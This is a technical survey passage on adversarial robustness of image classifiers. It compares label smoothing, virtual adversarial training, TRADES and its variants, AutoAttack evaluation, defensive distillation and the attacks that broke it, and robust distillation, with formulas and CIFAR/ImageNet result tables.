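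Other results on label smoothing within adversarial training are no more encouraging. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, smoothing raised PGD accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their own attack was 44.54% with smoothing and 44.70% without. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested smoothing with extra training images whose labels came from another classifier and were sometimes wrong. The researchers hoped that softer labels would limit the damage from these errors, but robust accuracy got worse, with no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

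Summers and Dinneen seem right about the mechanism but too optimistic about the benefit. Penalising logits on top of adversarial training takes little extra compute and sometimes adds a point or two of robust accuracy, but the gain depends on the network and tends to shrink as attacks improve. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which proposes a newer penalty of this type, acknowledges that critics have attributed the apparent robustness of earlier versions to obscured gradients.

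Soft labels have worked better in adversarial training when they carry information about the image. Uniform smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability, so the label for a picture of a cat rates "lorry" as likely as "dog". *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes methods that take soft labels from a second network or from the network's own earlier predictions. These methods have improved adversarial training and reduced robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training.

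## Matching predictions inside adversarial training

Adversarial logit pairing uses different objectives for the attack and the penalty, while a related group of methods uses the same objective for both. These methods search for the nearby image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the original, then train the network to reduce that difference. The best known, TRADES, is robust under strong attacks in its standard CIFAR-10 setting, although its advantage over plain adversarial training is smaller than it appears from the usual figures.

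### Virtual adversarial training

The idea began as a way to learn from images without labels. An ordinary attack needs the correct label, because it tries to make that label less likely. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues proposed a search that needs only the network's predictions. They developed the method and tested it more widely in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017).

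Let $p(x;\theta)$ be the probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to an image $x$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the current weights, held fixed. The attack looks for the small change $r$ that alters the prediction most:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(x+r;\hat\theta)\big)$$

The budget here limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole change, not the change to each pixel. Training adds the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(p(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(x+r^*;\theta))$ to the usual loss on labelled images. The penalty is averaged over labelled and unlabelled images. Because the prediction on the original image is held fixed, the penalty moves only the prediction on the altered image.

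A plain gradient step cannot find $r^*$. At $r=0$ the two predictions are equal, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore use the curvature. For small changes the divergence is about $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. $H$ is far too large to compute for an image, but a procedure called power iteration finds the direction without it:

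1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length one.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at $x + \xi d$, where $\xi$ is tiny (one millionth in the experiments). This gradient is approximately $\xi H d$.
3. Rescale the gradient to length one and use it as the new $d$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired.
4. Set $r^* = \epsilon d$.

Multiplying by $H$ stretches $d$'s component along the most sensitive direction more than the rest. Suppose an image has two pixels, with a curvature of 9 for the first and 1 for the second. A random starting direction of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (5.4, 0.8), or (0.99, 0.15) after rescaling. This raises the divergence from 43% to 98% of the largest possible value. One iteration was enough in the experiments, which kept the computation needed for training to about three times the normal amount.

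Skipping the iteration leaves a random direction, which serves as a control. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, test error was 18.56% with random directions and 14.87% with virtual adversarial ones. With all 50,000 labels, it was 6.67% without matching, 6.30% with random directions and 5.81% with virtual adversarial ones. These errors were measured on clean images, so they show better accuracy but do not measure resistance to attack.

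### Natural error and boundary error

TRADES applies a similar penalty to the problem of robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by dividing a network's robust error into two parts:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal R_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean images that the network gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to flip within the budget. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the published TRADES network for CIFAR-10 with 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 53.08% under AutoAttack. Its natural error is therefore 15.1%, its boundary error is at least 31.8%, and its robust error, the sum of the two, is at least 46.9%.

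Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase the error that attacks add, and vice versa. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line, divided into strips of width $\epsilon$ that belong alternately to the negative and the positive class. A classifier that follows the strips exactly makes no natural errors, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so an attacker can change its answer on all of them and its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack changes its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

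The boundary error can be bounded without knowing the label, by asking whether any image within the budget gets a different answer from the original. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the robust error:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal R_\phi(f) - \mathcal R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb E\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

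Here $f(x)$ is a single score whose sign is the network's answer, and $\phi$ is a smooth loss that grows as its argument becomes negative. The stars mark the lowest achievable values, and $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into excess error. The first term on the right measures how well the network fits the labels. The second is large when the score of some $x'$ within the budget has the opposite sign from the score of $x$.

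Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight for some data, though this is little evidence that it is tight for photographs. They tested the bound by training networks to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, and its two sides differed by less than 0.007. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value. There is no proof for more than two classes, and they call the algorithm for that case a heuristic.

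### The loss and the training loop

For many classes, with $p(x)$ for the network's probabilities and $\beta = 1/\lambda$, the TRADES loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The original paper writes the second term as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, while later work usually writes it as a KL divergence. Both forms lead to the same attack, because they differ only by the entropy of the clean prediction, which the attacker cannot change.

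A training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Add a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to each image. Without it the attack could not start, since the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image.
2. Take ten steps of PGD, each in the direction that raises the divergence, with a step size of 0.007 and a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255).
3. Update the weights to lower the sum of the label loss on the clean images and $\beta$ times the divergence.

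Suppose the cat photograph has logits (5, 2, 1) and its attacked copy has logits (3, 2, 1). The attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.94 to 0.67, but the network still classifies the image as a cat. The label loss on the clean image is 0.07, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.21. With $\beta=6$, the usual value, the total loss is 1.35, and the matching term makes up about 95% of it. Training therefore pushes the network strongly to bring the two predictions closer together, even though both are already correct.

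The search for the worst $x'$ is essential. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that matched predictions on clean images with those on copies with random noise added. Its accuracy was 94.64% on clean images but only 0.15% under twenty-step PGD.

### What raising beta does

A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on steady predictions and less on correct ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a small residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and attacked it with twenty steps of PGD. These are five of the results:

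| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As $\beta$ increases, the gain in robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost steadily shrinks. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, whereas raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point of robust accuracy and loses 2 points of clean accuracy. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easier to tell apart.

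The main results come from a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, where the first number gives the depth in layers and the second the width. With $\beta=6$, it scored 84.92% on clean images, 56.61% under twenty steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000. The small drop under the longer attack is a good sign, since squeezed and smoothed networks had lost much more when attacks ran longer. With $\beta=1$, the network scored 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under twenty steps.

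Two other attacks in the same paper reversed the order of these networks. Under one of them, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the network with $\beta=1$ scored 84.03% and the one with $\beta=6$ scored 81.24%. Both scores are within five points of each network's clean accuracy, so the attack was too weak to measure much besides clean accuracy.

TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers saw only the predicted labels. The average perturbation needed to fool the winning entry was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

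### How TRADES differs from adversarial logit pairing

Both methods compare a clean image with its attacked copy, but they differ in three respects.

| Method | What the attack maximises | What the penalty measures | Which input carries the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Loss on the correct label | No penalty | Attacked |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Loss on the correct label | Squared distance between logits | Clean and attacked |
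| TRADES | Divergence between the two predictions | KL divergence between probabilities | Clean |

(For adversarial logit pairing, the table describes the untargeted form with mixed training.)

TRADES compares probabilities, so it doesn't penalize adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves the prediction unchanged. It also trains on the perturbed images that make its own penalty largest. Logit pairing instead chooses images that increase the label loss, so it may never train on the image within the perturbation budget whose logits differ most from the original's.

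If the label loss applies only to the clean image and the network mistakes a clean cat for a dog, the matching term pulls the prediction for the attacked copy towards "dog" as well. The attack searches for any change in the prediction, so it may even have moved that copy towards "cat", in which case the matching term discourages the correct answer. Only the label loss on the clean image counteracts this.

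### AutoAttack

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack so that evaluators no longer have to choose a step size, a number of steps or a loss. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a ratio of logit differences.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.
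- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks often succeed on different images, so the combined score is usually lower than the score against any single attack.

The logit ratio prevents a defence from looking robust by rescaling its outputs. It divides the gap between the correct logit and the strongest wrong one by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. For the cat photograph, the ratio is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. It stays at 0.75 if the network halves all its logits or adds 10 to each.

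AutoAttack's fixed settings make it convenient, but a defence can score well just because it happens to resist these particular attacks. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test, therefore excludes networks that make random choices or run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. Croce and colleagues also invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, and they rank each model by its lowest known robust accuracy. Bunzel's survey gave 75.28% under AutoAttack for a model with 93.60% clean accuracy, while the RobustBench tables list a model with the same clean accuracy at 73.10%, probably because they use the lowest known figure.

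### TRADES and plain adversarial training compared

The table compares two WideResNet-34-10 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data, under AutoAttack at 8/255. *MixACM* (2021) reports the accuracies for plain adversarial training, and Croce and colleagues report those for TRADES. The training compute figures are estimates for a ten-step attack, counted in forward and backward passes, with normal training as 1.

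| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% | about 11 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.92% | 53.08% | about 12 |

TRADES needs slightly more computation because it updates the weights on both the clean and the attacked copies. It loses 2.2 points of clean accuracy but appears to gain 9 points of robust accuracy.

Much of this gain probably does not come from the matching term. Different groups trained the two networks, and choices such as the learning rate and when to stop training strongly affect robust accuracy. When Kanai and colleagues ran both methods in the same study, TRADES led by only 3.8 points on one network and 2.2 on the other. The original paper also reports a smaller lead, 2.1 points under twenty-step PGD, for the TRADES network with $\beta=1$, whose clean accuracy (88.64%) is closer to that of the adversarially trained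 network in the same table (87.30%).

RobustBench also lists a plain adversarially trained network from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), whose training stopped before robust accuracy began to fall. It scores 85.34% on clean images and 53.42% under AutoAttack, slightly better than TRADES on both, though it is twice as wide as the TRADES network. A fair estimate is therefore that the matching term alone adds two to four points on CIFAR-10.

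*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) found that plain adversarial training achieved a lower cross-entropy loss on attacked images than TRADES did. This doesn't contradict the accuracy figures, because cross-entropy penalises low confidence in correct answers as well as wrong answers. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on whether one cares about the network's answers or its probabilities.

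Neither method showed a clear advantage under transferred attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained with each method on adversarial images made using a normally trained network. TRADES with $\beta=1$ scored 87.60% and plain adversarial training scored 84.39%, but each was only about one point below its accuracy on clean images.

### Extra data, larger networks and the leaderboard

In the RobustBench tables as of May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network scores 73.71%, more than 20 points above TRADES. Several papers have more than one entry, which makes it possible to estimate where such gains come from. Each row of the table below compares two networks from the same paper. The first three rows come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* and the last from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

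| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding extra images, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, with extra images | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 points |
| WideResNet-34-20 to 70-16, without extra images | 56.82% | 57.14% | 0.3 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, with generated images | 67.31% | 70.69% | 3.4 points |

Extra images had by far the largest effect, and the larger network helped much more when trained on them. Both effects are about as large as the matching term's effect of two to four points, or larger.

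The matching term compares two predictions and needs no label, so TRADES can train on unlabelled images, as virtual adversarial training does. An early entry from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reached 59.53% with a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 53.08% for the original, slightly larger TRADES network.

The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the best is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. RobustBench lists each model's architecture and accuracy but not its training loss, so the ranking doesn't show which of the leading models use a matching term. The highest CIFAR-10 entry from a paper about such a term, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023), ranks ninth with 67.73% robust accuracy. None of the papers behind the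 top ten ImageNet entries mentions matching in its title, though their training recipes may still include it.

### What the KL term does to each image

The decoupled loss starts from an analysis of how KL divergence moves the two sets of logits. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, give the extended version. Let $z$ and $p$ be the logits and probabilities of the clean image, and $z'$ and $p'$ those of the attacked copy. The gradients of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$ are

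$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = p'_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k\big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]$$

The first is the gradient of a cross-entropy loss that uses the clean prediction as a soft label. The second is the gradient of a weighted squared error between logit gaps. TRADES therefore contains something close to logit pairing. Unlike logit pairing, it compares gaps between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit has no effect, and it weights each gap by the clean probabilities.

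These weights can be very small. In the earlier example, the attack reduces the gap between cat and dog from 3 to 1, but the weight on that gap is only 0.94 × 0.05, or about 0.04. The weights also come from the prediction on a single image, which may be wrong. Cui and colleagues make three changes. They let the squared error move the attacked logits as well as the clean ones, raise the weights to the power 0.4 (which turns 0.04 into about 0.29), and base them on the average prediction for the class. They tested the changes one after another on CIFAR-100:

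| Matching term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form with the same gradients | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error also moves the attacked logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Smoother weights | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Smoother weights averaged over the class | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows use mathematically equivalent losses, so the difference between them roughly indicates the noise. Letting the squared error change both sets of logits made no clear difference to robustness. Smoother weights account for most of the 1.6-point gain in robust accuracy, and averaging the weights over the class mainly improved clean accuracy.

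Cui and colleagues report the best robustness on RobustBench, but this holds only among networks of similar size, since larger networks lead both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables. With a WideResNet-28-10, the decoupled loss scores 67.73% on CIFAR-10 and 39.18% on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.31% and 38.77% for the entry from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. These gains of about 0.4 points are small compared with the effects of data and network size.

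### Matching a more confident target

Other variants change the target. TRADES trains the network to match its prediction on the attacked copy to its prediction on the clean image, which may be wrong or uncertain. Some methods instead use its prediction on an inverse adversarial example, an image altered to make the network more confident in the correct label. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* that as the inverse attack gets stronger, the network relies more on the background, which could mean recognising a sheep by the grass.

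Their method, DHAT, tries to remove the background's contribution from the target:

1. Alter the image within a budget of 4/255 to raise the network's confidence in the correct label, and record the logits.
2. Use an attention map, which estimates how much each pixel matters to the prediction, to select the background.
3. Give the network the background alone and subtract the resulting logits from those in step 1.
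4. Add a KL penalty that pulls the prediction on the attacked image towards the corrected target.

A second penalty makes the high-confidence logits less similar in direction to the background logits. Both penalties are added to an adversarial training loss, so the model learns to predict the label from the attacked image, whereas TRADES applies the label loss to the clean image.

A WideResNet-28-10 trained with DHAT reached 53.10% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 30.17% on CIFAR-100 and 41.70% on ImageNet. The best competing method in the same tests, which matched attacked images to uncorrected inverse examples, reached 52.17%, 29.03% and 40.18%. DHAT added about 1% to the computation on CIFAR-10. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.35% to 49.47% with the corrected target alone, to 49.73% with the second penalty alone, and to 50.25% with both.

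These gains are modest but consistent across datasets, and AutoAttack is a reasonable test. As with earlier penalties, the lead shrinks under a stronger attack, on CIFAR-10 from 1.8 points under ten-step PGD to 0.9 under AutoAttack. The main tables don't compare DHAT with TRADES or plain adversarial training. The evidence on overfitting is also less reliable than it looks, because one table lists DHAT's accuracy under PGD as 83.95%, which the main table lists as accuracy on clean images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a similar corrected target and second penalty.

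### When TRADES overstates robustness

The resemblance to logit pairing led Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, to look for gradient masking. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with $\beta=3$ and changed only the random seed. The table shows two of the runs:

| Test | Normal run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
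| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Auto-PGD, logit ratio | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is about half as robust under AutoAttack, even though it looks better on clean accuracy and PGD. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, does far more damage to it than PGD, a clear sign of gradient masking. Researchers often make this problem worse by saving the version of a network with the highest PGD accuracy during training.

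Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times for each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack.

| $\beta$ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

High learning rates also made the problem more common. With $\beta=3$ and a batch size of 128, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 removed it in all ten runs. Reducing the rate during training did not help when $\beta$ was 1. All three runs were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

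Li and colleagues attribute the instability to the matching term. When a run becomes unstable, the gradient of the KL term jumps while that of the label loss stays fairly steady. Accuracy on the attacked training images sometimes even rises above accuracy on the clean ones, which means the perturbations have started to help the network. They propose that, because the attack tries to increase the same divergence that the update tries to reduce, the network can learn to make the attack fail instead of becoming robust. Plain adversarial training may make this harder because it ties the attacked image to a fixed label. The explanation fits the measurements, but it does not show why a smaller weight on the matching term makes instability more likely.

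The remedy checks whether an attack has converged by using the gradient at the end of the attack to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. A value near zero means that the attack has nearly converged, and a high value suggests a rugged loss surface. If the value exceeds a threshold after an epoch (one pass through the training data), the procedure adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise causes large errors and therefore large weight updates, which can move the network out of the rugged region. The procedure also does not save any version of the network whose value is above the threshold.

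With the same seeds, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of normal runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, as expected if the excess did not reflect real robustness. Clean accuracy was 52.90%, half a percentage point below normal runs.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline for tasks with several classes. That seems right for small values of $\beta$ and for datasets with many classes, but too broad for the setting in which TRADES became well known. On CIFAR-10, they found one unstable run out of six with $\beta=1$ and none out of six with $\beta=6$. The published network with $\beta=6$ also kept 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.5 points below its accuracy under twenty-step PGD. That gap is no larger than in the normal runs on CIFAR-100.

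## Copying a teacher network's outputs

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to transfer a large network's accuracy to a small one. As a defence, it has had mixed results. Stronger attacks defeated defensive distillation, in which the student copies an ordinary teacher, within nine months. A later approach attacks the student during training and has it copy a robust teacher. Small networks trained this way have been several points more robust than those trained with adversarial training.

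### Temperature

Distillation usually softens the probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the cat photograph with logits (5, 2, 1), a temperature of 1 gives the usual probabilities of 0.94 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.02 for fox. A temperature of 5 gives 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22, and a temperature of 100 gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The order never changes, but the wrong classes weigh more in the loss at higher temperatures. The student then learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a fox, which is information the label "cat" doesn't contain.

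With $q$ for the teacher's softened probabilities and $p$ for the student's, the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}(p(x), y) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

The factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that come from dividing the logits. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between the two networks' logits for class $k$, $\bar\Delta$ the average difference and $K$ the number of classes. As the temperature rises, the second term (leaving out $\alpha$) approaches

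$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)^2$$

Distillation at a high temperature is therefore almost the same as matching logits by squared distance, except that it ignores a constant added to all of them. (Choosing a temperature after training, to correct a network's confidence, is a separate technique.)

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used a teacher and a student of the same size and design:

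1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train the student on those probabilities, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the student.

Papernot et al. (2016) tested defensive distillation against an attack that changes up to 112 pixels by a large amount to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. On MNIST, the attack succeeded for 95.89% of targets without distillation, 24.67% at a distillation temperature of 5 and 0.45% at 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unmodified images dropped by less than 1.4 points. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defence also stopped the one-step gradient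 attack.

The theoretical argument concerned the slope of the network's output. If $g_k$ is the rate at which logit $k$ changes with one pixel, the probability of class $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{p_i}{T}\Big(g_i - \sum_k p_k\,g_k\Big)$$

For fixed logits, raising the temperature $T$ doesn't always shrink the slope of a class probability with respect to a pixel, because the slope also depends on the probabilities, which change with $T$. If the logits are 5 for "cat" and 2 and 1 for the other classes, a pixel that affects only the cat logit changes the probability of "cat" faster at a temperature of 2 than at 1. At high temperatures, though, the probabilities are nearly equal and the slopes shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$. Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said the point needed further analysis.

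But training changes the logits. To give the cat photograph probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 when the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network has to produce logits of (500, 200, 100). The logits and their slopes both become 100 times larger, which cancels the factor $1/T$. As with halving the logits, this rescaling leaves the network's decisions just as easy to change.

Large logits change the arithmetic at temperature 1. With logits of (500, 200, 100), the probability of "dog" is about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$. These networks' 32-bit numbers cannot represent anything positive below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a probability of exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. Here the differences are (1 − 1, 0 − 0, 0 − 0), so every gradient is zero and an attack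 that follows the gradient leaves the input unchanged.

Distillation at a temperature of 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. These tiny gradients were an early case of gradient masking, although Papernot and colleagues took them as a sign of a smoother network.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported the first break of this defence. On MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature 100. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100 before the softmax, which turns (500, 200, 100) back into (5, 2, 1) and restores the gradient. With this and two small changes to how the original attack chose pixels, they reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4%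 of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images for an undistilled network, though they had tuned it for distilled ones.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, left out the softmax altogether. For a target class $t$, their attack looks for a small change that lowers

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

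For the distilled cat photograph and the target "dog", $f$ starts at 500 − 200 = 300. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of two logits, which doesn't vanish even when the logits are large. The attack succeeds once $f$ falls below zero, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until "dog" leads by $\kappa$.

Using logits is not enough for an attack to defeat distillation, which also stops the logit version of the original few-pixel attack. That version gives equal weight to changes in the logits of all the wrong classes, so it may reject a useful pixel because the pixel affects the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted.

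The new attacks succeeded on 100% of images on both datasets, with or without distillation. Because they could change an image by any amount, the size of the change they needed is more informative than the success rate. The table gives the average size for randomly chosen target classes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure of change | Ordinary network | Distilled at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, number of pixels | 16 | 19 |
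| MNIST, $\ell_2$ norm | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, number of pixels | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ norm | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change to any pixel | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the three measures of the change needed to fool the network rose by about 80%. Even so, the $\ell_\infty$ change needed on CIFAR-10 was 0.023, well within the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Temperature had no visible effect on MNIST, where its correlation with the $\ell_2$ change needed was −0.05 across networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100.

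Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also broke the defence, without using the distilled network's gradients. The attack raised $\kappa$ until the ordinary network was very confident in the wrong answer. At $\kappa=40$, nearly all of the examples fooled the distilled network too. Between two ordinary networks, $\kappa=20$ was enough.

### Attacking the student during training

Defensive distillation never showed the student an attacked image. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, attack the student at every training step and ask it to give the attacked image the prediction that the teacher gives the clean one:

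$$\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}(p(x), y)$$

PGD computes the perturbation $\delta$ to raise the student's loss on the correct label. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments $\alpha$ was 1, so the label was used only to compute $\delta$. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proves that at temperature 1 the matching term gives the same weight updates as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the labels.

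Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't saturate the softmax the way defensive distillation does. They trained the teacher at temperature 1, so its logits have an ordinary size, and the student learns to produce logits of the same size.

The students were MobileNetV2 networks, which are designed for phones and have about 5% as many parameters as the WideResNet-34-10 teacher. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave the student 80.50% clean accuracy and 46.90% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Robust distillation from a TRADES teacher gave 82.63% and 50.42%, and the robust accuracy fell only to 49.98% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised robust accuracy from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%. Both methods took 41 hours to train the student, not counting the time to train the teacher.

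RSLAD, which Zi and colleagues proposed in 2021, also replaces the label with the teacher's predictions in the attack. The attack searches for the image within the budget where the student's prediction differs most from the teacher's prediction on the clean image. The student then learns to match that clean prediction on both the clean and the attacked image. This is close to TRADES, but the target is the teacher's clean prediction instead of the student's own.

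*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CGARD, one of the strongest recent methods. CGARD searches for two altered copies of each image at once. The first is an attack on the student. The second must leave the teacher at least as confident in the correct label as it is on the clean image. The search makes the student's prediction on the first copy differ as much as possible from the teacher's prediction on the second. The student then learns to make its prediction on the first copy match a mixture of the teacher's predictions on the first copy (weight 0.7) and the second (weight 0.3).

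The same paper retrained the main earlier methods under one set-up, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher that scored 54.33% under AutoAttack. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.50% | 48.04% | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| TRADES | 82.78% | 47.63% | 80.98% | 46.51% |
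| Squeeze training | 83.43% | 50.01% | 80.05% | 47.12% |
| Method of Goldblum and colleagues | 83.29% | 50.01% | 81.80% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 83.86% | 49.95% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 82.19% | 50.86% |

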